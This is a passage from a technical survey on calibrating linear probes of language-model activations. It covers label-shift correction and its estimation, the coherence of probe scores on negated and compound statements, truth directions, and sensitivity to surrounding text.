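Losses that do limit sharpness replace the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. *Label smoothing* uses, say, 0.95 and 0.05. The best logit for a true statement is then 2.94, even on separable data, but 0.95 is the builder's choice and may not match how often such statements are true. Success rates from repeated sampling also give softer targets, and these are based on measured results. A problem that the model solves three times out of five has a best logit of 0.41. Problems with five successes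 or none still have targets of 1 or 0, so they keep pushing the weights to grow.

*Focal loss*, which Pingkit offers as an option, reduces the influence of examples that the network already classifies confidently. This counteracts overconfidence, but focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. With its exponent set to 2, the score that minimises it for an event with a 90% chance is about 0.70. It can improve ECE when this pull towards 0.5 offsets the overconfidence from fitting too few examples, but how well the two cancel will change with the amount of data.

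The measure used to choose the final probe may matter as much as the loss. Log loss and Brier score on held-out data penalise weight vectors that are too large, while AUROC does not. An example in Pingkit's documentation stops training on validation loss instead of the default AUROC. The measures may conflict less when choosing a layer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the layers and reading positions with low Brier scores were largely the ones with high AUROC. But the Brier score partly measures ranking, so this overlap is weak evidence of where ECE is lowest.

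## How a change of base rate moves the right probability

Even a probe with the right weights and bias is calibrated for only one base rate. Suppose we train a probe on statements of which half are true, then run it on statements of which a tenth are true. Its scores will be too high, even if true and false statements each have the same distribution of activations as before. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error and a simple correction.

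### Deriving the correction

Let π be the base rate in the training data and π′ the new one. For a statement with activation h, Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(true | h) / P(false | h) = [p(h | true) / p(h | false)] · π / (1 − π)

The ratio in square brackets compares how often this activation occurs among true statements and among false ones. Label shift leaves that ratio alone by definition, so only the last factor changes. Taking logarithms gives

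new logit = old logit + logit(π′) − logit(π), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives the formula for any number of classes. The formula multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the class's new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A calibrated score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that the statement is true. If the training set was balanced, a drop in the base rate to 10% multiplies those odds by 1/9, and the score should become 0.31. A rise to 90% multiplies them by 9, and the score should become 0.97. At the 10% base rate, a statement needs an original score above 0.9 before it is more likely to be true than false.

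The next table uses a hypothetical probe that scores every statement either 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated at a base rate of 50%. It gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones.

| Base rate | True among those scored 0.8 | True among those scored 0.2 | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
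| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

When the base rate changes, the mean score moves in the same direction, but by much too little. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe the same effect in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, using a hypothetical pneumonia classifier. It was trained on X-rays from a group of patients in which 0.1% had pneumonia, and in January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. They suspect the true share is even higher, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare will lean towards "healthy" in doubtful cases.

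The base rate matters most when the activations carry little evidence. If the invented probe gave only scores of 0.95 and 0.05, and was calibrated at a base rate of 50%, its ECE at a base rate of 10% would be only 0.08, compared with 0.40 if it scored everything 0.5.

The correction also needs calibrated scores to start from. If the weights and bias are twice as large as they should be, a statement that deserves 0.80 scores 0.94, and moving to a base rate of 10% brings it down to 0.64 instead of 0.31. (The correction is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and the offset as the intercept, which temperature scaling lacks.)

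### Balanced training sets create the same offset at home

A probe can have the wrong base rate even on data from the same source as its training examples. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If only one patient in 100 has the disease in the clinic, a score of 0.80 from a classifier trained on that study should be lowered to 0.04.

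Probe builders do much the same when they discard true or false statements until the classes are equal, or when they pair each right answer with one wrong answer. Balanced class weights have the same effect as balanced sampling. They added 1.77 to every logit for the Swahili maths problems, which equals logit(0.5) − logit(0.145). In these cases the builder can count the natural base rate before balancing the data, so the correction takes almost no extra work. But it is easy to forget, because a balanced test set won't reveal the error.

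### Why correctness probes keep meeting new base rates

The base rate of a correctness probe is the model's accuracy, so it changes with every new set of questions. For example, it is likely to fall substantially when a probe calibrated on school arithmetic is used on competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B answers 71.6% of English maths problems correctly, but only 14.5% of Swahili ones. If only the base rate differed between the two sets, each logit from an English-trained probe would need to fall by 2.70 on the Swahili problems, which would turn a score of 0.80 into 0.21.

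A better model raises the base rate. If a new version raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, an answer that should have got a score of 0.60 should now get 0.80, assuming nothing else has changed. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a new model, because its activations will usually differ too.

The base rate also depends on what the probe predicts. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then judge them with a single "Yes" or "No". They tested predictors of whether the program passes its tests and predictors of whether the model's verdict is right. If 30% of the programs passed and the model rejected all of them, the base rate would be 30% for program correctness and 70% for verdict correctness, even though the programs and activations are the same.

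Correcting a correctness probe without labels therefore requires estimating the model's accuracy on ungraded questions. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) distinguishes estimating the share of positives in a dataset from predicting a classifier's accuracy on it. For a correctness probe, the positives are the questions the language model answered correctly, so their share is the model's accuracy and the two tasks have the same answer. A method that could estimate this reliably on any dataset would largely remove the need for graded benchmarks, so the assumptions behind these methods are worth checking carefully.

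### Estimating the base rate without labels

*Black-box shift estimation*, the method of Lipton and colleagues, starts from the probe's error rates on labelled data from home. Let TPR be the fraction of true statements that score above 0.5 and FPR the fraction of false ones that do. Under label shift, neither changes. On the new data, then,

share scoring above 0.5 = TPR · π′ + FPR · (1 − π′)

and solving for π′ gives (share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For the invented probe, TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.2. If 26% of new statements score above 0.5, the estimated base rate is 0.06/0.6, or 10%. With more classes, the equation becomes μ = Cq, where μ holds the share of each verdict on the new data, C is the confusion matrix (the rate of each verdict within each true class) and q holds the unknown base rates.

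The method needs labelled home data with examples of every class, unlabelled new data, and a confusion matrix that can be inverted. It doesn't need calibrated scores. A probe's confusion matrix can be inverted whenever its TPR and FPR differ, but a small difference makes the estimate very noisy, because the method divides by it. With 200 new statements, the invented probe's estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. A weak probe with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.17 at the same base rate, and its estimate would often be negative.

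*Expectation-maximization*, the method of Saerens and colleagues, uses the scores themselves:

1. Take the training base rate as the initial estimate.
2. Correct every new score with the formula above, using the current estimate as π′.
3. Replace the estimate with the mean of the corrected scores, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

On the invented probe's data with a true base rate of 10%, the estimated base rate goes from 0.50 to 0.36, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18, and eventually settles at 0.10. Each round increases the likelihood of the new data. The procedure needs no confusion matrix, but it needs scores calibrated at the old base rate.

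Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 balanced examples, applied it to test sets of 1,000 examples with different base rates, and repeated this ten times.

| True base rate | Expectation-maximization | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
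| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods gave estimates that were too close to the training base rate of 50%, and the confusion matrix's estimates were further off. At a true base rate of 10%, correcting with the estimate from expectation-maximization raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true base rate. Errors in the estimate matter more for probabilities than for classifications. If the estimate is 14.7% when the true base rate is 10%, an original score of 0.80 is corrected to 0.41 instead of 0.31.

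They also propose a likelihood-ratio test for whether the base rate has changed. The test was significant in all ten runs at every base rate other than 50%, and in none at 50%. Latinne and colleagues (2001) applied the same procedure to plain logistic regression, and the classification rate on a hard map-labelling task rose by 5.8%.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, address the need for calibrated scores by first recalibrating the classifier on labelled home data, using a method that amounts to Platt scaling when there are two classes. They then run expectation-maximization as before, except that they set the old base rate to the mean of the calibrated scores on the home data instead of the fraction of examples labelled true.

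Suppose a probe's scores average 0.60 on home data of which half is true, and we enter 0.50 as the old base rate. The first round then moves the estimate to 0.60 even if the new data is identical to the old, so the procedure corrects for a shift that never happened. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data and no shift, the estimate does not change only if the old base rate equals the mean score. They also prove that the likelihood is concave, so the local maxima that Saerens and colleagues worried about are not a problem.

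This combination beat black-box shift estimation on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain why in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Black-box shift estimation, the confusion-matrix method, is roughly maximum likelihood with a very coarse calibration, which loses information. With a probe, it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same verdict. Maximum likelihood is guaranteed to find the right base rate only if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix can be inverted.

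*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method that needs a weaker form of calibration. The method first estimates the base rate from the class shares among the most confident predictions, then works down through the less confident ones, updating the estimate after each. It did better than expectation-maximization on two image datasets, but it assumes that most predictions are confident and that the confident ones are nearly always right. Those assumptions are not safe for a correctness probe with an AUROC of around 0.75.

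An estimated base rate can also help estimate calibration error on new data without labels. Popordanoska and colleagues do this by reweighting labelled home data to match the estimated class shares. Their calibration-error estimates were more accurate with the true shares, so part of the error came from estimating the base rate. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) reweight home data to recalibrate a classifier and also consider class-conditional conformal sets.

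Some systems instead treat the model's average score as a bias to correct. The one in *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) takes the average output over past inputs and divides most of it out. If only 10% of statements are true and a calibrated model averages 0.10, the system at its default strength would raise a score of 0.10 to 0.37. The report acknowledges that this step lowers accuracy when the class shares are extreme. An average of 0.10 could mean that the model leans towards "false" or that most of the statements really are false, and only labels can distinguish the two.

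### Harder questions are rarely pure label shift

All of these estimates assume that the activations of right answers have the same distribution in both datasets, and that those of wrong answers do too. This is easy to test with some graded answers from both. Lipton and colleagues show that under label shift, the output of any fixed classifier keeps its distribution within each class, so the probe's scores for right answers should look the same in both datasets, as should its scores for wrong answers. AUROC and the cutoff that maximises TPR minus FPR are quick checks. Neither depends on the base rate, so if the assumption holds, they should differ between the datasets only by chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, that cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles for one language model, so something other than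 the base rate must have changed.

The code experiments of Campos and colleagues are also evidence against the assumption. They trained predictors on either LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, or BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that call software libraries, and tested them on the other. Pure label shift would have preserved the predictors' ranking ability, but no predictor of verdict correctness kept it reliably across the two benchmarks.

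Predictors of program correctness transferred better, but largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less able to tell good from bad programs for the same problem. This affects the base-rate correction, because the output of a probe that detects difficulty already reflects some of the fall in accuracy.

Suppose a probe detects only difficulty. It gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy problem and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one, and the model gets 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones right. On an even mixture of the two, the base rate is 50% and the AUROC is 0.90. On a new dataset with only hard problems, the base rate is 10% and every score is 0.1, so the probe is still perfectly calibrated, although its AUROC falls to 0.5. This is covariate shift, so the scores need no correction, and the label-shift correction would wrongly lower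 each one from 0.1 to 0.012. Real probes probably rely only partly on difficulty, so the full label-shift correction will often go too far.

Errors in the other direction arise when the new dataset contains different kinds of mistake. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* models this by splitting each class into hidden subclasses whose shares can change. For example, suppose that the wrong answers scored by the earlier probe, which gives either 0.8 or 0.2, are either slips or misconceptions. The probe gives 0.8 to 10% of the slips and 50% of the misconceptions, which the model states as confidently as facts. In the original dataset, a quarter of the wrong answers are misconceptions, so 20% of wrong answers score 0.8, as before.

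On the new dataset, half the answers are still right, but three quarters of the wrong ones are misconceptions. Now 40% of wrong answers and 60% of all answers score 0.80. Black-box shift estimation gives a base rate of 67%, when the true rate is 50%. The correction then raises the score of 0.80 to 0.89, but only 67% of those answers are right, so the uncorrected score was more accurate.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) gives evidence that the make-up of the negative class can matter this much. It studies probes that detect whether a video model has already seen the footage it needs to answer a question. A baseline that predicted this from elapsed time alone had an AUROC of 0.950 when all the "not ready" clips came from before the relevant footage. With the label's meaning unchanged, the AUROC was 0.527 when those clips came from both before and after it.

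Unlabelled scores can be used to partly test the label shift assumption. If it holds, the histogram of new scores is a mix of the home histograms for right and wrong answers, in unknown proportions. If no mix fits, the assumption is false, but a good fit doesn't prove it true. In the example with misconceptions, the new scores have exactly the distribution that 67% right answers would produce under label shift, so more unlabelled data wouldn't help. Grading 100 randomly chosen answers would help, because it estimates the base rate with a standard error of at most 0.05 and needs no assumption about activations.

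### Experiments that set the base rate

Resampling a labelled test set, for example by removing right answers at random until 10% of the remaining answers are right, is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of a base rate. Label shift then holds by construction. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a correctness probe, although it requires only saved scores and labels.

The nearest evidence concerns output probabilities. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) study models that return a probability for each option in a user-supplied list. They tested a commercial model called Jev, two open models and several comparison systems on five datasets covering requests to digital assistants, financial sentiment, hate speech and question types. They saved each system's probabilities once, drew many sets of class frequencies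 at random, and resampled the test examples to match. Because resampling alone raised ECE by up to 0.014, they compared each result with the result on a test set resampled at the original frequencies.

Under moderate shifts, the average increase in ECE was mostly below 0.015. Under stronger shifts it reached 0.048 for one of the open models on financial sentiment. These increases are far smaller than the invented probe's in the table, but they don't show that probes are safe from changes in base rate. Iqbal and colleagues measure ECE on the confidence in the predicted class, which can hide a uniform bias. By that measure, the invented probe's ECE at a base rate of 10% would be zero instead of 0.26. Their random frequencies also centre on those of the training data, so the average includes many small shifts.

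They also tried expectation-maximization without labels. Jev has no known training base rate for these tasks, so they used its mean prediction on a development set instead. This lowered Jev's ECE under shift by 0.027 on financial sentiment and by 0.018 on hate speech, with no significant change on the other three datasets. On those two datasets, the correction raised the ECE of every model without task training when they used the true class shares as the old base rate. This failure is expected from Alexandari and colleagues' proof, because these models' mean predictions were far from the true shares.

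Recalibrating with labelled data reduced the error much more than the label-free correction did. On hate speech, the label-free correction lowered Jev's mean ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254, while recalibration on labelled development data followed by expectation-maximization lowered it to 0.071. Most of the error had little to do with base rates, since Jev's ECE on that dataset was already 0.279 before any shift.

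## Negated, conjunctive and disjunctive statements

Inserting "not" into every statement in a dataset reverses every label, so a base rate of 30% becomes 70%. Joining statements with "and" or "or" usually also changes the base rate, and any of these edits can change the activations. But the underlying facts stay the same, so probability theory limits how the new scores can relate to the old ones. A tester can check these limits without knowing which statements are true.

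### The constraints on related scores

Let p be the score of statement A and q the score of statement B. Under the definition Hess and Levine use, a set of scores is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Coherence limits the scores of negations, conjunctions ("and") and disjunctions ("or") as follows.

| Statement | Coherent scores | With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7 |
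|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − p | 0.2 |
| A and B | from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q) | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| A or B | from max(p, q) to min(1, p + q) | 0.8 to 1 |

If A is true with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7, the probability of "A and B" is between 0.5 and 0.7. It is lowest when A and B are never false together, because one of them is then false with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. It can't exceed 0.7 because "A and B" can't be true more often than B alone.

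The conjunction and the disjunction also constrain each other, since P(A or B) = p + q − P(A and B). If A and B are independent, the conjunction should score 0.56 and the disjunction 0.94. Scores of 0.55 and 0.85 each lie within the ranges in the table but are incoherent together, because a conjunction at 0.55 requires a disjunction at 0.95.

Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that, under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of scores has a coherent replacement that does better no matter which statements are true. For example, if a probe gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, subtracting 0.15 from each gives coherent scores of 0.55 and 0.45. The total squared error then falls from 0.45 to 0.405 if the statement is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false.

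### Coherent scores can be miscalibrated, and calibrated scores incoherent

Training for coherence does not guarantee calibration, as the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe on BoolQ showed. A probe that scored every statement 0.9 and every negation 0.1 would be perfectly coherent, but its ECE would be 0.40 if half of the statements were true.

A probe can also be calibrated on both affirmative and negated statements while its scores for a statement and its negation don't sum to 1. For example, a probe might distinguish true from false affirmative statements but not true from false negated ones. It gives each affirmative statement a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and 80% of those scored 0.8 and 20% of those scored 0.2 are true. It gives every negated statement 0.5, and half of those are true. The ECE is zero on both sets, but the two scores for each pair add up to 1.3 or 0.7.

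Calibration does rule out one kind of incoherence: a mean score other than 0.5 on a dataset that contains every statement together with its negation. Exactly half the items in such a dataset are true. If the probe's mean score is 0.6, its ECE on the whole dataset is at least 0.10, and a tester can establish this without labels. A mean of 0.5 doesn't prove calibration, because errors can cancel out across pairs.

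### How the test sets were balanced

If half of all statements are true and we pair them at random, 25% of the conjunctions and 75% of the disjunctions are true. Both base rates differ from the 50% in the balanced single statements used to calibrate a probe, even without any change in the activations. The usual correction for base rates would turn a score of 0.80 into 0.57 for the conjunctions and 0.92 for the disjunctions.

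The main test sets avoid this by balancing true and false statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) follows Marks and Tegmark in making each part of a conjunction true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that both parts are true half of the time. For disjunctions of general scientific facts, it makes each part true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, so that half of the disjunctions are true.

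Each of their other disjunctions gives two possible answers about one subject, such as that the city of Korla is in either Azerbaijan or Russia. At most one answer can be correct, so a coherent score for the disjunction is exactly p + q. Here too, half of the disjunctions are true.

Rebalancing also changes the mix of false conjunctions. In the balanced test set, 83% of false conjunctions have one true part, compared with 67% when balanced statements are paired at random. False conjunctions with one true part are probably harder to recognise than those with none, so moving from the test set to random pairs is not pure label shift.

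### Probes that fail on negations

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations of affirmative statements, and it classified new affirmative statements accurately. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the network failed when they inserted "not" into the statements. According to Bürger and colleagues, they concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann also found that the network and CCS probes failed on negated statements even when the training data included some. Probes on medical text likewise tend to reject true negated sentences.

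One such feature could be the likelihood of the text. "The city of Paris is in France" is both likely and true, whereas "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still ends with the most likely country. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations, and 0.95 and −0.89 for statements about Spanish translations. A probe that tracked likelihood would do well on the affirmative statements but give many of its highest scores to false negated ones.

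Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better in the larger models, so they must have used something in addition to likelihood.

In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and line up in still later ones. A probe can therefore fail on negations in one layer of a model and work in another.

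Adding the negations of the city statements to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated statements about translations. But these experiments test only the direction of a probe, because Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean activation from each dataset and use probes without a bias. Centring the data this way puts the threshold in roughly the right place without labels if the dataset is balanced, but moves the scores the wrong way at other base rates. Suppose true statements have an average logit of 2 and false ones −2, and only 25% are true. The overall mean is −1, so centring adds 1 to every logit, whereas the base-rate correction would subtract 1.10.

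### A truth direction and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger and colleagues explain the failures on negations with two directions in activation space. They model the activation of a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · s · t_P

Here μ is the mean activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie further out than false ones, but with negated statements the order is reversed.

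The model has consequences for calibration that Bürger and colleagues do not derive. True affirmative statements are displaced from the mean of affirmative statements by t_G + t_P, and true negated statements are displaced from the mean of negated statements by t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction t_G + t_P. The displacement of true negated statements along this direction is proportional to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖². If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

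Suppose that the probe is calibrated on affirmative statements and that its bias suits both affirmative and negated statements. Suppose also that t_G and t_P are orthogonal, that the remaining variation along the probe is normally distributed with the same variance for both forms, and that both datasets are balanced. Calibrating the probe on negated statements then requires multiplying every logit by (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²). The table sets ‖t_P‖² to 1.

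| Squared length of t_G | Multiplier for the logit | What a score of 0.88 should be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.34 |

In the first two rows, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones more often than not, but it is overconfident. Temperature scaling on negated data could fix this. In the last row, the probe would need Platt scaling with a negative slope.

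Bürger and colleagues tested their two-dimensional model mainly on activations from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, taken from layer 12 at the last token. They used six datasets of affirmative statements on topics such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, plus negated versions of each. Projecting the activations onto t_G separated true from false statements of both forms with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting them onto t_P gave an AUROC on unseen topics close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as their model predicts. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in five other language models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

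They then built a probe, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which projects each activation onto t_G and onto a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to the two projections. The second direction lets the threshold differ between affirmative and negated statements. With affirmative and negated training data, TTPD classified 93.9% of statements on unseen topics correctly, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression, 92.2% for a difference-of-means probe and 84.8% for CCS. TTPD therefore had no advantage over logistic regression in this test, where the test statements had the same form as the training data.

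The errors are more informative about calibration than these averages. TTPD misclassified roughly 200 statements about cities, all of them false, although true and false city statements separated perfectly along t_G. The scores for false statements were too high, and shifting the threshold would have corrected all the errors. The same problem occurred with negated statements about cities and translations. Bürger and colleagues suggest that learning the direction before the bias helps the direction transfer but makes it harder to find a bias that transfers well. With logistic regression, the direction failed more often.

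Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures on negations come mainly from the language model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted a test AUROC above 0.5 as success.

| Language model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 |
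| Llama-2-13B, with and without chat training | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with and without instruction training | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The trend supports their argument, and the kind of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. But an AUROC above 0.5 only means that a probe ranks statements better than chance. In the two-direction model, a difference-of-means probe achieves this whenever t_G is longer than t_P, and the second row of the table of multipliers shows how overconfident such a probe could be. Bao and colleagues expect TTPD to offer little benefit on capable models, because the affirmative and general directions become more alike. That could well be true for ranking, but even a fairly short t_P affects calibration, as the first row shows.

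### Transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions

Bürger and colleagues found that a direction learned from affirmative and negated statements also separates true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, and that adding compound statements to the training data helps only slightly. To look for further truth directions, they averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false statements in each dataset, then computed the principal components of these averages. Including conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not produce a third large component. However, after they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a direction trained partly on conjunctions still worked for compound statements on other topics. The activations therefore contain some extra information about compound statements, although it accounts for little of the variance.

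When trained only on affirmative and negated statements, TTPD classified conjunctions and disjunctions more accurately than logistic regression or CCS. On number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", its accuracy was 98% for "larger than" and 99% for "smaller than". Logistic regression reached 90% and 92%, but its accuracy varied much more between random training samples (standard deviations of 15 and 11 points, compared with 1 point for TTPD). These comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the language model doesn't seem to treat every statement as either affirmative or negated.

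Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on all the single statements, including negated ones, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements. They used Bürger and colleagues' data but wrote out the subject in both halves of each disjunction, to match the conjunctions. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both forms. AUROC was notably higher for conjunctions than for disjunctions on the topics of animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

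AUROC is a poor test of whether a probe responds to "and" and "or", because a probe can score perfectly on each type of statement separately by counting true parts. For example, a probe could give a two-part statement 0.1 if neither part is true, 0.5 if one is, and 0.9 if both are, whichever word joins them.

| Test set | No true part | One true part | Two true parts | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
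| Balanced conjunctions | 9% (false) | 41% (false) | 50% (true) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Balanced disjunctions whose parts exclude each other | 50% (false) | 50% (true) | none | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The probe gives 0.5 to both conjunctions and disjunctions with one true part, although all such conjunctions are false and all such disjunctions are true. It still ranks every true statement above every false one within each form, so AUROC does not reveal the problem. A coherence check would reveal it without labels. If the parts score 0.9 and 0.1, the conjunction should score at most 0.1 and the disjunction at least 0.9. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is also a stricter test than AUROC, if the threshold is the same for both forms.

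Neither paper reports ECE, a Brier score or coherence for negations, conjunctions or disjunctions. Bao and colleagues measure ECE and Brier scores on question answering and on tasks with a supporting passage, but those results don't show whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing for a disjunction as for a single statement. The missing measurements would need no new data, because anyone with the saved activations could score each statement, its negation and the compounds that contain it, then count how often the scores break the limits.

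### Sensitivity to the surrounding text

The experiments on logical forms give the language model one statement at a time. In practice, other sentences usually come first, and some of them bear on whether the statement is true. To test how probes respond to such context, Schouten and colleagues gave language models a premise followed by a hypothesis and compared the probes' scores for the hypothesis with and without the premise. One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions with supporting facts. For example, the premises may state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during the winter there, while the hypothesis states that New York's shortest period of daylight is in June. These premises contradict the hypothesis and would support the answer "December".

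The next table gives mean scores for the two most accurate logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b. Schouten and colleagues trained one probe without premises and the other with premises. A negated premise is one that the prompt calls "incorrect".

| Condition | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a supporting premise | 0.78 | 0.92 |
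| After a negated supporting premise | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| After a contradicting premise | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| After a negated contradicting premise | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Both probes' scores shift in the right direction in response to premises, even though one probe was trained without them. The results for negated premises are harder to judge. When the prompt calls a supporting fact incorrect, the mean score rises from 0.50 to about 0.60, although a reader who trusts the prompt should not become more confident in the hypothesis. The rise would make sense if the language model relied partly on information from its training that the fact is correct.

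Irrelevant text is a clearer problem. For the probe trained without premises, a premise whose characters had been replaced with random ones moved the score 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. A probe calibrated on isolated statements could therefore become miscalibrated when unrelated text precedes them.

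The mean scores do not show how well calibrated the probes are, because Schouten and colleagues set the scale by giving all probes the same variance on hypotheses without premises, rather than by matching scores to observed frequencies. Their scores also always pass the negation test. For each hypothesis, they average the score of the version marked "correct" with 1 minus the score of the version marked "incorrect", which makes the final scores for the two versions add up to 1.

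### A comparison with output probabilities

The closest direct measurement of coherence uses probabilities in a model's output rather than probes. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, the commercial decision model from the base-rate experiments. For each of 160 items with three possible labels, of which exactly one applies, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two.

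| Source of the probability | Mean distance of a negation pair's sum from 1 | Mean sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-token probability | 0.293 | −0.264 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized confidence | 0.122 | +0.054 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Asking the same model to write its confidence more than halved the mean distance and reversed the direction of the average error. Coherence therefore depends on how a probability is read out, and two probes on the same language model might differ as much.

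Jev did better on negations than on combinations of labels. The probabilities it gave to the three labels in separate questions added up to 1.14 on average. Its probability for "either X or Y" was 0.137 lower on average than the sum of its probabilities for X and for Y, although the two should be equal because the labels are mutually exclusive.

The excess probability across the three labels is also a calibration error, and it can be detected without knowing which label is correct. One label in three is correct by design, but Jev's mean probability was 0.380, so its ECE on these questions must be at least 0.047. Jev's negation errors were largest where it was least certain. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.142 when its probability for the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and by 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or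 at least 0.9. If probes behave similarly, an average over easy statements, such as city locations, would understate their incoherence on statements they are less certain about.

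## Controlled changes of wording, topic and source

Rewording a statement, unlike negating it, leaves its label unchanged, so ideally a probe's score would stay the same too. Most transfer tests can't check this because a new dataset usually changes the wording, topics and kinds of wrong answer all at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto tried to change one of these at a time, and for changes of wording they measured ECE as well as AUROC.

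### One medical question in four styles

They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each one once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. In the clinician's shorthand, a textbook question about the cause of right-sided heart failure becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

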